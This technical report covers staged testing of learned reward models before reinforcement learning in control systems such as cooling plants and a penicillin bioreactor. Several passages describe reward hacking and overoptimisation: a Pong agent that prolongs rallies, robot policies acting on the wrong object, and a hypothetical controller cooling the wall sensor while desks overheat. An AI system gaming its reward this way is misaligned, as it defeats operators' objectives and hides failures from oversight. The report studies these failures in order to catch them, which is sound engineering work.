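# Testing learned reward models in stages before reinforcement learning in control systems

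## Learned rewards, controllers and the three stages of testing

A reward model is a function, learned from data, that scores how well a controlled system is doing. It may score a state, an action or a whole run. Engineers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The learned score then replaces the formula in reinforcement learning, a family of methods that change a controller by trial and error so that it collects more reward.

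The true objective is what the operator wants from the system. The reward model only estimates it, and a method that raises the estimated reward will tend to push the system towards cases where the estimate is too high. Testing in stages is meant to find these errors while the reward model still has little or no influence on the equipment.

### The control loop

Sensors measure the equipment (engineers call it the plant), a controller computes an action from the measurements, the plant responds, and the sensors measure again. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, write this loop in a form that, without the reference signal a controller may also receive, comes to

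$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k), \qquad y_k = h(x_k, v_k), \qquad u_k = \pi(y_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state of the plant at step $k$, $u_k$ is the action, $y_k$ is the sensor readings, and $w_k$ and $v_k$ are disturbances and measurement noise. The controller, or policy, is $\pi$. The designer adds an objective and constraints $g(x_k, u_k) \le 0$, which express limits such as a maximum temperature. A reward model usually scores states from the readings $y_k$, so it has to give the same score to any two states that produce the same readings.

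*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, provides an example of a conventional controller. Every two to five minutes, the controller gives each server cabinet a number of "cooling requests": three if the cabinet has stayed above its critical temperature for two minutes, two if it is above its warning temperature, and one if it is heavily loaded and warming up. If there are no requests, the controller raises the coolant temperature setpoint by 0.1 °C, which saves energy. If there are two or more, it lowers the setpoint by 0.3 °C per request, so two cabinets above the warning temperature make four requests and lower it by 1.2 °C. The setpoint stays between 18 and 30 °C.

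That rule uses no reward. It is a good candidate for a baseline controller, the trusted controller already in use, against which engineers compare every change. A learned reward becomes attractive when the operator also cares about things the rule ignores, such as pump wear or the comfort margin before a heatwave, and finds it easier to judge them in a log than to weigh them in a formula.

### Planning with a reward and training on one

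A planning controller uses the reward while the plant runs. At each step it generates a set of candidate action sequences, its proposals, and predicts with a model of the plant where each would lead. It adds up the learned reward along each predicted path,

$$\hat J(A) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \hat r(o_h, a_h),$$

where $A$ is a proposal of $H$ actions $a_h$ and $o_h$ are the predicted observations. It then builds a plan that favours the high scorers, executes only the start of it, and repeats the whole procedure from the new state. How strongly it favours them is its search strength.

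Policy optimisation uses the reward earlier, during training. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Once training ends, the policy goes straight from readings to actions and nobody needs to compute the reward again.

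This difference matters for testing. If a planning controller has a bad reward, the operator can switch the search off, and the reward stops affecting actions from the next step. Deleting the reward model does not fix a trained policy, because the reward's errors have already shaped the policy's parameters. Schoellig and colleagues also list constraint satisfaction among the guarantees available for predictive control, the family that includes planning controllers, but they list no intrinsic guarantee for reinforcement learning without a plant model. Where such a guarantee holds, it holds even if the reward is wrong, because it depends on how well the engineers know the plant. A planning controller is therefore a sensible place to first let an unproven reward influence control.

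### How engineers learn a reward

In preference learning, people compare. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors two clips of one to two seconds each and asked which was better; the contractor could also call a tie or decline to compare. To turn such answers into a score they used the Bradley–Terry model. Write $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the learned reward summed over a segment $\sigma$. The predicted chance that a person prefers segment 1 is

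$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R(\sigma^1) - \hat R(\sigma^2))}}.$$

If the two returns are equal, each clip has a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the clip with the higher return a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers probable. If $\hat r$ gives a clip a 73% chance, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$ when the person chose that clip and about 1.31 when they chose the other. People also make careless mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues built in a 10% chance that an answer is random. With 700 comparisons, they nearly matched what reinforcement learning achieved with the real reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks.

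The formula uses only differences in reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same amount to every reward leaves the fit unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary. An alarm that trips "when the reward falls below 2" is therefore meaningless until someone ties the scale to an outcome measure, which is a measurement of all or part of the true objective that does not use the reward model. Christiano and colleagues normalised their rewards before training the policy. After such rescaling, a gap of 1 may no longer correspond to 73%.

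Demonstrations are another source. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded expert behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. In the maximum-entropy version, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) review in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the probability of a demonstrated run $\tau$ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau)}}{Z_\theta},$$

where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the run's total reward and $Z_\theta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. A run that scores 1 higher is thus about 2.7 times as likely to appear. The trouble is that several rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well. Suppose an operator has kept the coolant at 22 °C for a year. A reward for cool servers explains the log, and so does a reward for never touching the setpoint. The two would part ways on the first hot day.

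The simplest labels mark success or failure. A classifier trained on them outputs a probability of success, which is used as the reward. If the goal is a specific state, the reward can be 1 when the system reaches it and 0 otherwise. Yu and colleagues note that such a sparse reward makes training inefficient, and that designers often use the distance to the goal instead. Using distance assumes that getting closer to the goal is always progress.

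### Why a good fit can still be a bad target

The usual check on a reward model is to hold back some labels and count how often the model agrees with them. High agreement is evidence that the model is accurate on runs like those in the data, but optimisation changes which runs occur.

The learned reward is the true reward plus an error, $\hat r = r + e$, so selecting for high $\hat r$ selects for both high $r$ and high $e$. For example, a reward model might be exactly right on 990 of a plant's 1,000 operating points and wildly overrate the other ten. It is correct on 99% of the points, and it will look perfect if the logs contain none of the ten. But a controller that picks the highest-scoring point will pick one of the ten every time.

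*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring robot behaviour, sets a stricter requirement for training rewards than for other uses. Average accuracy is a reasonable requirement for filtering a fixed dataset or ranking finished policies, since nothing is searching for mistakes in the scores. For a training reward, the survey requires that there be no exploitable region at all, which is far harder to establish and can't be proved with any finite set of labels.

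The problem is worse in control systems because a competent baseline controller keeps the plant out of unsafe states, so those states are missing from the logs. Suppose raters compare hours of cooling data in which no server overheated. They will mostly prefer the hour that used less energy. A reward that only penalizes energy use would fit those labels almost perfectly, but a policy trained on it would let the coolant warm until the servers overheat. The same raters would have preferred higher energy use in those states, but no one asked them.

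Christiano and colleagues ran into a version of this in the video game Pong. When they trained the reward only on comparisons gathered early on, it sometimes captured only part of the true objective. Maximising that reward produced a player that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, which led to endless rallies.

Overoptimisation occurs when continued optimisation raises the learned reward while the true objective gets worse. It can happen in planning as well as in training. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found that harder search cut the true return by up to 76% in simulated tasks, with held-out label accuracy between 0.75 and 0.97. Some failures can also become more common while the overall success rate rises. The robot policies that Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained in *CriticHack* succeeded more often but also acted on the wrong object more often. Engineers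 therefore need failure classes, which are named kinds of bad outcome that they count separately from other failures.

One standard remedy is to keep collecting labels as the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues reached that conclusion, and it is probably right where experience is easy to collect. On a physical plant, however, it means visiting the bad states to label them. Each refit also produces a new reward model, so the old test results only partly apply. The other standard remedy is a penalty that keeps the optimised policy close to a reference policy. Liu and colleagues present it as a way to limit exploitation of an imperfect reward. It does limit how far the policy can drift, but someone has to choose the penalty's weight, and choosing it well takes evidence about where the reward goes wrong.

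### Three stages of increasing influence

The stages differ in how much the reward may affect the plant.

In stage 1, the learned reward has no influence on the live system. Engineers use it to score recorded runs, optimise against it in a simulator, and then compute it on the live system without using it for control, which is called shadow scoring. Any policy trained in the simulator at this stage is used only for testing and never leaves the simulator. Stage 1 is meant to catch disagreement with the labels, errors that an optimiser can already find in simulation, and scores that change when live sensor data replaces recorded data.

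Stage 2 gives the reward limited influence through a bounded controller, typically a planner with restricted search strength and tight limits on its actions. When the system reaches a limit, a fallback controller, often the baseline controller, takes over. This stage is meant to catch errors that appear only when the reward's effect on the plant creates states that were in neither the logs nor the simulator.

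Stage 3, policy optimisation, begins with a decision on whether to allow it at all. Its checks are meant to catch overoptimisation, including cases where one class of failure slowly grows while the overall average rises.

Staged release is an established idea for trained policies. For example, Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes a path from offline tests through shadow mode and a small trial release to full deployment. The sequence for reward models combines separate practices, and no known published standard prescribes it. The most similar work is on language models. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) validate a safety judge, a model that returns the probability that a reply is harmful, before using it as a reward. They fix its question and confidence threshold, check it against human labels, train against it while using other judges to count the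 harmful replies it lets through, and finally have people audit a sample of outputs from late in training. They set only the rule for the threshold in advance, and their setting has no plant that could be damaged.

Their results are still a good argument for testing in stages. The judge confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful replies in one human-labelled set. When they trained on the judge's probability, the amount of harm that it passed fell in all eleven runs, according to their main reference judge. When they trained on the same probability converted to a yes or no, that amount rose in both runs. The judge and its offline record were identical in the two cases, so the record could not have predicted the difference.

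Gates separate the stages. At each of these decision points, the reward must meet criteria fixed in advance before it gets more influence. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, explains that fixing the criteria in advance stops a tired team from promoting whatever looks good on the measurements they happened to check. A gate also needs an outcome between approval and rejection. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026), which deals with policies in industrial processes, allows the operator to defer to fallback control, because a wrong approval can cause a safety violation, while holding back only means missing the improvement.

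Gates can also fail without anyone noticing. *Beyond Reward Hacking*, a 2026 study of a humanoid robot's training, describes a gate that approved all seven increases in difficulty at almost exactly the fastest pace its timer allowed. A gate that always approves cannot show whether a controller is competent. The study also found a threshold that was too high to be useful. It required a foot to stay in the air for 50% of each swing, but the figure for the reference motion was only about 30% at half amplitude. Both faults are easy to check for, and the same checks apply to reward models, though the study does not propose them for that purpose. Engineers can submit a deliberately broken reward to confirm that the gate rejects it, and they can measure the baseline controller against the gate's outcome criteria before requiring anything new to meet them.

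## Deciding what the reward must get right before testing it

Engineers need to write down the criteria for passing each stage before testing begins. They state the true objective, choose outcome measures, define the failure classes, take hard constraints out of the learned part of the reward, set aside test data, and appoint evaluators who did not label the training data. Most of these steps have precedents in published work on reward design. The order is this report's own synthesis, chosen because engineers need a clear objective before they can measure it and definitions of failures before they can count them.

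### An office cooling plant

In a hypothetical office building, a central plant sends cool air to every room. The baseline controller holds the temperature at each room's wall sensor at 23 °C during working hours. The operator wants a reward that reflects comfort as the occupants judge it, so the occupants answer 2,000 comparisons over one summer. In each comparison, an occupant says which of two half-hours they have just spent in the same room was more comfortable. A neural network learns a comfort reward from these answers using the Bradley–Terry model. Its five inputs are the wall sensor's temperature and humidity, the temperature and flow of the supply air, and the time of day.

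The idea is realistic. *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (2023) describes a controller that used thermal preferences from 58 occupants, though the controller ran in a simulated building.

In one room the wall sensor sits under the air vent. On hot afternoons the vent keeps the sensor at 23 °C while the desks by the window reach 27 °C. The reward's score is high because its inputs are almost the same as on a pleasant afternoon. Only a few of the 2,000 comparisons come from that room in hot weather, so they barely affect the fit. A controller that maximised this reward could blow cold air at the sensor, so the failure class is a cool sensor in a warm room.

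### From an objective to a definition of failure

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, repeat a standard textbook rule that the reward should specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. In the office, that means measuring whether people are comfortable at their desks rather than whether the supply air stays at 14 °C. Knox and colleagues also ask whose interests the objective should cover. The office's occupants want comfort, the tenant wants a low electricity bill, the maintenance crew wants the compressor to last, and everyone needs fresh air.

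Only the occupants supplied labels. An occupant comparing two half-hours at a desk cannot tell how often the compressor started, so the reward model could not learn that frequent starts are bad, however many comparisons it was trained on. Engineers can find an omitted objective like this without running anything, by checking which of the listed outcomes the labellers could perceive.

A formula can have the same gap. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) uses a typical hand-written reward,

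$$R_t = -\rho\,\lambda_E P_t - (1-\rho)\,\lambda_P\, \mathrm{PPD}_t\; \mathbb{1}[\text{occupied}]\; \mathbb{1}[\mathrm{PPD}_t > 20],$$

where $P_t$ is electricity demand, $\mathrm{PPD}_t$ is the predicted percentage of people dissatisfied with the temperature, $\rho$ sets the trade between them, and the $\lambda$ factors adjust the units. It has no term for wear. A controller also gains nothing by getting the predicted share of dissatisfied people below 20%, which may or may not be what the tenant had in mind.

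The next step is to choose outcome measures, which for the office could be logged desk temperatures, complaints, metered electricity use and the number of compressor starts. None of them may be an input to the reward. They should also come from the actual rooms, because nearly all reinforcement learning studies of thermal comfort rely on population-level comfort models, simulated comfort labels or building-level data, according to *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention* (2026).

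A single measure can mislead. Knox and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car whose safety driver takes over early, which makes the car look worse on distance between takeovers but better on distance between collisions. In the office, complaints might fall because people have bought desk fans, but the desk loggers would still show the heat.

A failure class needs a definition that two people would apply in the same way. Here, an occupied room counts as a failure if a desk logger reads above 26 °C for 30 minutes while the wall sensor reads below 24 °C.

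### Keeping hard constraints out of the learned part

On a hot day, letting in less outdoor air makes a room cooler. The occupants will probably prefer the cooler half-hour, so a reward fitted to their answers will give higher scores for closing the air dampers. The engineers could add a penalty for stale air, but a large enough gain in comfort can outweigh any finite penalty. The minimum fresh-air flow should instead be a hard limit on the controller's actions, regardless of the reward.

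In *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026) tested several ways of combining a constraint with human preferences in a simulated tank where microorganisms make penicillin. The controller sets the feed of nutrient, or substrate, and too much of it slows growth. The aim is to make as much penicillin as possible in a fixed time while keeping the biomass at or below 3.7 mol/L, so that the organisms get enough oxygen. A predictive controller does this well but needs a lot of computation. Gerold and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate it, limiting the training data to leave room for improvement, and then tried to improve the network by reinforcement learning.

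They cut 350 ten-minute snippets from simulated runs and collected 2,133 preferences between pairs of them. They labeled some pairs automatically, using rules they derived from watching the expert label pairs. A snippet that broke the biomass limit lost to one that did not, and two that both broke it tied. Substrate of 1 mol/L or more counted against a snippet. A snippet won if it started with more penicillin than the other ended with. The expert judged the remaining pairs, where the main question was how to weigh penicillin now against extra biomass that would speed up production later.

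The preference reward was the average of three separately trained networks, a common defence against overoptimisation. Averaging helps when the networks make different mistakes. It would help little in the office plant, because all three networks would use data from the same badly placed sensor.

Gerold and colleagues then drew heatmaps of the reward, varying two of its six inputs at a time and holding the other four constant. The maps showed that the preference reward penalised biomass violations only weakly and gave low scores to high substrate. This check takes little effort and found a real weakness, but a heatmap can only show errors in the reward's inputs. The office reward does not have desk temperature as an input, so no heatmap of it could reveal the cool sensor in the warm room.

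They compared the preference reward with a hand-written one, which adds up the penicillin concentration and subtracts penalties for abrupt changes in feed and for biomass violations, the latter with a weight of 20. They also tested a hybrid reward that adds a learned network to the hand-written formula. For each reward they trained 25 policies and reported the best three, running each for 150 steps from 100 starting conditions. The table also includes results for other snippet lengths and for a method without a reward model.

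| Controller, or training signal for the policies | Average return | Violations in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive controller | 116.16 | 0 |
| Imitating network before improvement | 96.36 | 3 |
| Preference reward, 10-minute snippets | 106.83, 106.48, 103.46 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hand-written reward | 108.85, 105.76, 104.19 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Hybrid reward | 110.05, 104.32, 100.93 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Preference reward, 5-minute snippets | 101.68, 99.20, 94.11 | 0, 0, 0 |
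| Preference reward, 20-minute snippets | 101.44, 109.21, 111.53 | 0, 171, 283 |
| Preference reward, mixed lengths | 108.37, 108.34, 108.18 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Direct preference-based policy optimisation | 112.19, 111.29, 109.73 | 1,857, 4,376, 1,575 |

The hybrid reward produced the best single policy of the three main rewards. But its top three policies averaged 105.1, compared with 105.6 for the preference reward and 106.3 for the hand-written one, and returns varied by about 20 between starting conditions. The study supports the claim that all three rewards can improve the network, but it does not establish which is best.

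The return in the table is the hand-written reward without its violation penalty. It can show whether the expert's advice about biomass leads to more penicillin, but it doesn't measure the value of any other knowledge in the labels. A test on a real tank would also need an outcome measure independent of both the formula and the network.

Snippet length mattered because each label applies to a whole snippet. If a 20-minute snippet breaks the limit for one minute, the label does not show when the violation occurred. The mixed set did well because shorter snippets made the limit clearer and longer ones showed more of the benefit of biomass.

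The violations also show why a weighted penalty is not a hard constraint. The best policy from the 20-minute snippets exceeded the limit 283 times, by 0.041 mol/L on average. If the penalty is 20 times the excess at each step, those violations lower its return by about 2.3 points per run, to 109.2. The best mixed-length policy never exceeded the limit but scored 108.37, so choosing between the two by penalised return would favour the policy that breaks the limit.

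### Hybrid rewards

A hybrid reward has the form $\hat r = r_0 + g$, where engineers write $r_0$ and the correction $g$ is learned from people's comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model applies to the sum, so $g$ only has to correct what $r_0$ gets wrong.

This can save a lot of labels. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on robot tasks, with the correction limited to values between −1 and 1. In a simulated button-pressing task with 10% of the labels wrong, policies trained on a hybrid reward with a simple distance formula succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16.0% for policies trained on a reward learned from preferences alone. With 15% of the labels wrong, the success rates fell to 46.0% and 2.3%.

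The hybrid still reached 100% success when the formula's sign was reversed, because the correction learned to undo the formula. This is useful when the formula is wrong, but it also means that training can still override a safety rule written into $r_0$. Limiting the correction at each step only partly protects the rule, because small differences add up. If the correction can differ by at most 2 between two steps, the differences over 11 such steps can total 22, which outweighs a penalty of 20 for one violation.

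Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, aim the correction at cases where the formula scores bad behaviour too high. If the formula already ranks a pair of runs correctly, their training loss pushes the correction towards zero on both. If it ranks the pair wrongly, the loss discourages changes to the preferred run's score, so the correction mostly lowers the score of the rejected run. They weaken both effects over time in case the formula is wrong in some other way.

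They compare runs from a policy trained on the current reward with runs from a reference policy. A plant's baseline controller is a natural reference, but at this stage the trained policy should run in a simulator.

### Learning a policy without a reward model

In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, An, Lee and colleagues (2023) train a policy directly from preferences, without a reward model. They argue that learned rewards often miss the structure of the real reward, partly because people may judge a snippet by one moment in it rather than by a sum over all its moments. Their method moves the policy towards the actions in preferred snippets and away from those in rejected ones.

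The distance $d(\pi, \sigma)$ is the average gap between the policy's actions and the recorded actions in snippet $\sigma$. For a preferred snippet $\sigma^+$ and a rejected one $\sigma^-$, training raises the logarithm of

$$s = \frac{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)}}{e^{-d(\pi,\sigma^+)} + e^{-\lambda d(\pi,\sigma^-)}}, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

The factor $\lambda$ stops the policy from drifting away from both. Suppose the distances are 0.2 and 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, $s$ is 0.60 and stays there if both distances grow by 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the same increase lowers $s$ from 0.52 to 0.40.

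In the penicillin study, this method gave the highest return of any improved policy, 112.19, but with 1,857 violations. The policy closely resembled the predictive controller but settled at a biomass slightly above the limit, by an average of 0.016 mol/L. Even so, a penalty of 20 times the excess would lower the return by about 5.9 points per run, to 106.3, just below that of the best policy from the ordinary preference reward.

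Without a reward model, engineers also have nothing to score logs with, plot on a heatmap or give to a planning controller, so they can only test the finished policy rather than testing in stages. *RoDiF* (2026) notes that methods without a reward model save computation, but on a plant where mistakes are expensive, a reward that people can inspect separately is probably worth the extra computation.

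### Reserving data and choosing evaluators

The reward model must be tested on data it was not trained on, and splitting the comparisons at random does not ensure this. In the penicillin study, each of the 350 snippets appears in about 12 of the 2,133 comparisons on average, so a random split would put most snippets in both the training and test sets. The office engineers should therefore reserve whole days of data for testing, and preferably some whole rooms, before training starts. How much test data they need depends on how rare the failure is.

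Each time the team looks at the reserved data and then adjusts the reward, that data becomes a little more like training data. It's safer to tune on a separate set and open the reserved one once, at the gate.

The evaluators should be people who did not label the training data. If the expert behind the automatic rules in the penicillin study also judged the tests, high agreement would show that the network had learned the rules, but not that the rules were right. For the office, the evaluators could be occupants from another floor and a building engineer. They need to see the desk temperatures, because with only the wall sensor's log they would repeat the reward's error.

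### Eight sanity checks

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on autonomous driving. They designed the checks mainly for hand-written rewards but suggest that these can also partly evaluate learned ones. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while failing any of the last four is a warning to examine it more closely.

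| Check | What to look for | Possible case in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Terms that reward a method instead of an outcome | A bonus for high airflow |
| 2. Preference order | Pairs where people agree and the reward ranks them the other way | Hot desks scoring above a mild afternoon |
| 3. Risk tolerance | Gambles that the reward favours and people would refuse | Slightly better comfort most days for a small chance of a dangerously hot room |
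| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that earns reward | Cold air aimed at the wall sensor |
| 5. Missing attributes | Desired outcomes that have no effect on the score | Compressor wear |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome | Separate penalties for warm air and predicted discomfort |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Retuning the reward until the policy looks good | Adjusting weights to suit one simulated summer |
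| 8. Incomplete specification | No stated reward, discount factor, time step or end condition | A daily score with no stated time step |

These faults are common. Thirteen of the 19 publications clearly used reward shaping, and all eight teams that described their design process had used trial and error. Knox and colleagues also compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate scored the crash higher.

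To work through the second check by hand, suppose the evaluators rank four afternoons in the office room with the badly placed sensor.

| Afternoon | Wall sensor | Desks | Learned return | Evaluators' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 °C | 23 °C | 9 | 1 |
| B | 24.5 °C | 24.5 °C | 5 | 2 |
| C | 23 °C | 27 °C | 8 | 3 |
| D | 28 °C | 28 °C | −4 | 4 |

Four afternoons make six pairs. The reward and the evaluators agree on five and disagree on B and C. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such counts into the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient,

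$$\sigma_{TAC} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}},$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs in agreement, $Q$ is the number in disagreement, $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only for the people. Here it is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. A value of 1 means full agreement and −1 means the reverse order.

Without afternoon C, the coefficient would be 1, so the check depends on someone including the failure. Muslimani and colleagues recommend choosing runs with clearly different behaviour. In their small grid world, scores from 12 runs closely tracked those from 1,200. Twelve ordinary afternoons might still miss the bad sensor, so the set should contain at least one run from every named failure class.

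The coefficient also does not reflect how serious a disagreement is. In a driving example from the same work, a successful trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so it ranks above staying parked, although people would rather stay parked. One pair out of six is again wrong, so the coefficient is again 0.67, even though the mistake is far worse.

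The third check measures this kind of error by finding the point of indifference, where the expected reward is zero. Setting $10p - 50(1-p) = 0$ gives a success probability $p$ of 5/6, so a policy can crash on up to one trip in six and still be acceptable under this reward. Knox and colleagues could evaluate nine published driving rewards. Even under the strictest, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17 and still be acceptable.

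Some evidence suggests that comparing orders helps engineers. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tuned the reward for a simulated lunar lander. The resulting policies landed on the pad in 63% of runs when the practitioners could see the coefficient and in 20% when they could not. Each group had only five or six people, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

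Close pairs need separate treatment because people judge them less reliably. Office occupants may be unable to tell 23.0 °C from 23.4 °C, and if they are made to choose, their guesses are recorded as labels. An and colleagues found that a model trained on preferences could give very different predictions for two almost identical snippets unless they added a smoothing term.

Engineers can measure the problem by showing a person some pairs again later. If the person gives the better answer with probability $q$ each time, independently, the two answers match with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. A match rate of 68% implies that $q$ is about 0.8, so even a perfect reward would agree with only about 80% of those labels. At a match rate of 50%, the labels carry no information about which option is better. Engineers should record such pairs as ties and leave them out of any test of whether the reward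 ranks runs correctly. The ties will also matter when a planner has to choose between the tied options.

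## Checking the reward on recorded data

Once the criteria are fixed, engineers can start testing on an ordinary computer with the reserved comparisons and the plant's logs, without training a policy against the reward. Held-out accuracy and calibration are routine checks in machine learning. Starting with the checks that need the fewest resources is only a practical suggestion, and the figures for the office cooling plant are hypothetical.

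### Accuracy, overall and by failure class

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of reserved comparisons in which the reward gives the higher total to the option the person preferred. If the office engineers reserved 400 of their 2,000 comparisons, and the preferred option gets the higher total in 340 of them, the accuracy is 85%.

That figure should be compared with an upper limit and a simple baseline. The occupants' own consistency sets the upper limit, perhaps 90% here. For the baseline, a one-line rule that picks the half-hour when the wall sensor stayed closer to 23 °C might score 80%. The network would then be only five points better than a rule with the same blind spot.

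The engineers should also compute accuracy within each failure class. Suppose 12 of the 400 pairs compare a half-hour with a cool sensor in a warm room with an ordinary half-hour, and the reward gets three of them right. Leaving those pairs out would only raise the overall accuracy from 85.0% to 86.9%, so the problem is hard to see in the average. Random guessing would get three or fewer of the 12 right about 7% of the time, so the engineers cannot be sure that the reward is worse than chance here, but its accuracy on these pairs is clearly below 85%. They can collect more comparisons from that room on hot days.

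Scoring a hot room as comfortable is usually more dangerous than scoring a comfortable room as hot, because optimisation pushes the system towards states that the reward model overrates. Counting the two kinds of error separately is therefore useful.

### Calibration

The Bradley–Terry model also gives a probability for each option. The reward is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people choose each option. To check this, engineers group the reserved pairs by the predicted winner's probability.

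| Average predicted probability | Pairs | Predicted winner preferred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62 | 62% |
| 80% | 100 | 84 | 84% |
| 99% | 200 | 194 | 97% |

The average gap between prediction and outcome, weighted by the number of pairs, is $0.25 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 2 = 2.5$ percentage points, which is small. But if eight of the 12 pairs with the cool sensor fell in the bottom row and accounted for five of its six errors, the reward would be well calibrated on average and still often wrong, with high confidence, about the one failure that the engineers already know of.

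Some miscalibration is easy to repair. If runs given a 90% chance of winning win only 75% of the time, the score differences are twice as large as they should be, because 90% corresponds to a difference of 2.2 and 75% to 1.1. Halving every reward fixes this and leaves the ranking of runs unchanged. The repair matters when a controller adds the reward to another term, such as an electricity price, because a reward that is too large would make it spend too much on electricity to improve comfort.

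### Spurious inputs and unfamiliar conditions

A reward can fit the labels by relying on an input that is correlated with outcomes in the data but does not cause them, a problem called causal confusion. Rewards fitted to control logs are especially prone to this because the baseline controller reacts to the plant. In the office, the controller raises the airflow when a room gets hot, so high airflow and discomfort appear together in the logs. A reward fitted to these data may learn that high airflow is bad. A controller that maximised this reward would cut the airflow in a hot room, making the room hotter.

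Accuracy on held-out data will not reveal this, because the same baseline controller produced that data. A better check, similar to the heatmaps in the penicillin study, is to change one input in a recorded half-hour and recompute the score. If changing the time from 10:00 to 15:00 lowers the score as much as two extra degrees would, the reward is using time of day as a substitute for heat. Airflow is harder to judge because people dislike draughts, so someone who knows the building has to decide how large an effect is plausible. The edited record may also describe a situation that cannot occur, in which case its score means little.

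Splitting the data by season, site or operating mode is another way to break such coincidences. The engineers could leave out the data from September, or from one floor, when training the reward and then test it on that data. If accuracy is 85% on new days in familiar rooms but 70% in new rooms, the reward has probably learned facts about particular rooms. The engineers should also test Monday mornings separately, because the plant is then cooling a building that warmed up over the weekend. The result on the worst split is more informative than the average. Some splits will be impossible. The office has labels from only one summer, so nothing in the data supports using the reward in winter.

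Finally, the engineers can train the reward model several times from different random starting weights and score the same afternoons with each copy. If the copies rank the afternoons differently, the labels do not determine their scores. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the copies may share a mistake.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Comparisons test a reward only on the pairs that people judged. A reward distance compares two whole functions over a set of transitions, where a transition $(s, a, s')$ is a state, an action and the next state. The difficulty is that two rewards can look quite different and still lead to the same best behaviour. Multiplying every reward by 5 changes nothing that matters to an optimiser, and neither does potential shaping,

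$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ assigns a number, the potential, to each state. Over a run of $T$ steps the discounted extra terms cancel in pairs and leave $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. The first part vanishes in a long run, and the second depends only on where the run started, which the controller cannot change.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores these differences, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. The first step is canonicalisation, which converts each reward to a standard form without shaping:

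$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are independent random states and $A$ is a random action. A higher potential at $s$ lowers both $R(s,a,s')$ and the average reward for leaving $s$. The formula subtracts that average, so the two effects cancel. The same happens at $s'$ with the signs reversed.

In a simple example, a room is either warm or comfortable, both states are equally likely, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. The original reward is 1 if the room is comfortable at the end of the step and 0 otherwise. The shaped copy of this reward uses a potential of 10 for comfortable and 0 for warm.

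| Transition | Original | Shaped copy | Either one after canonicalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm to warm | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Warm to comfortable | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Comfortable to warm | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Comfortable to comfortable | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the shaped copy, the average reward is 5 for leaving the warm state, −5 for leaving the comfortable state, and 0 overall. The second row is therefore $10 + 0.9 \times (-5) - 5 - 0 = 0.5$.

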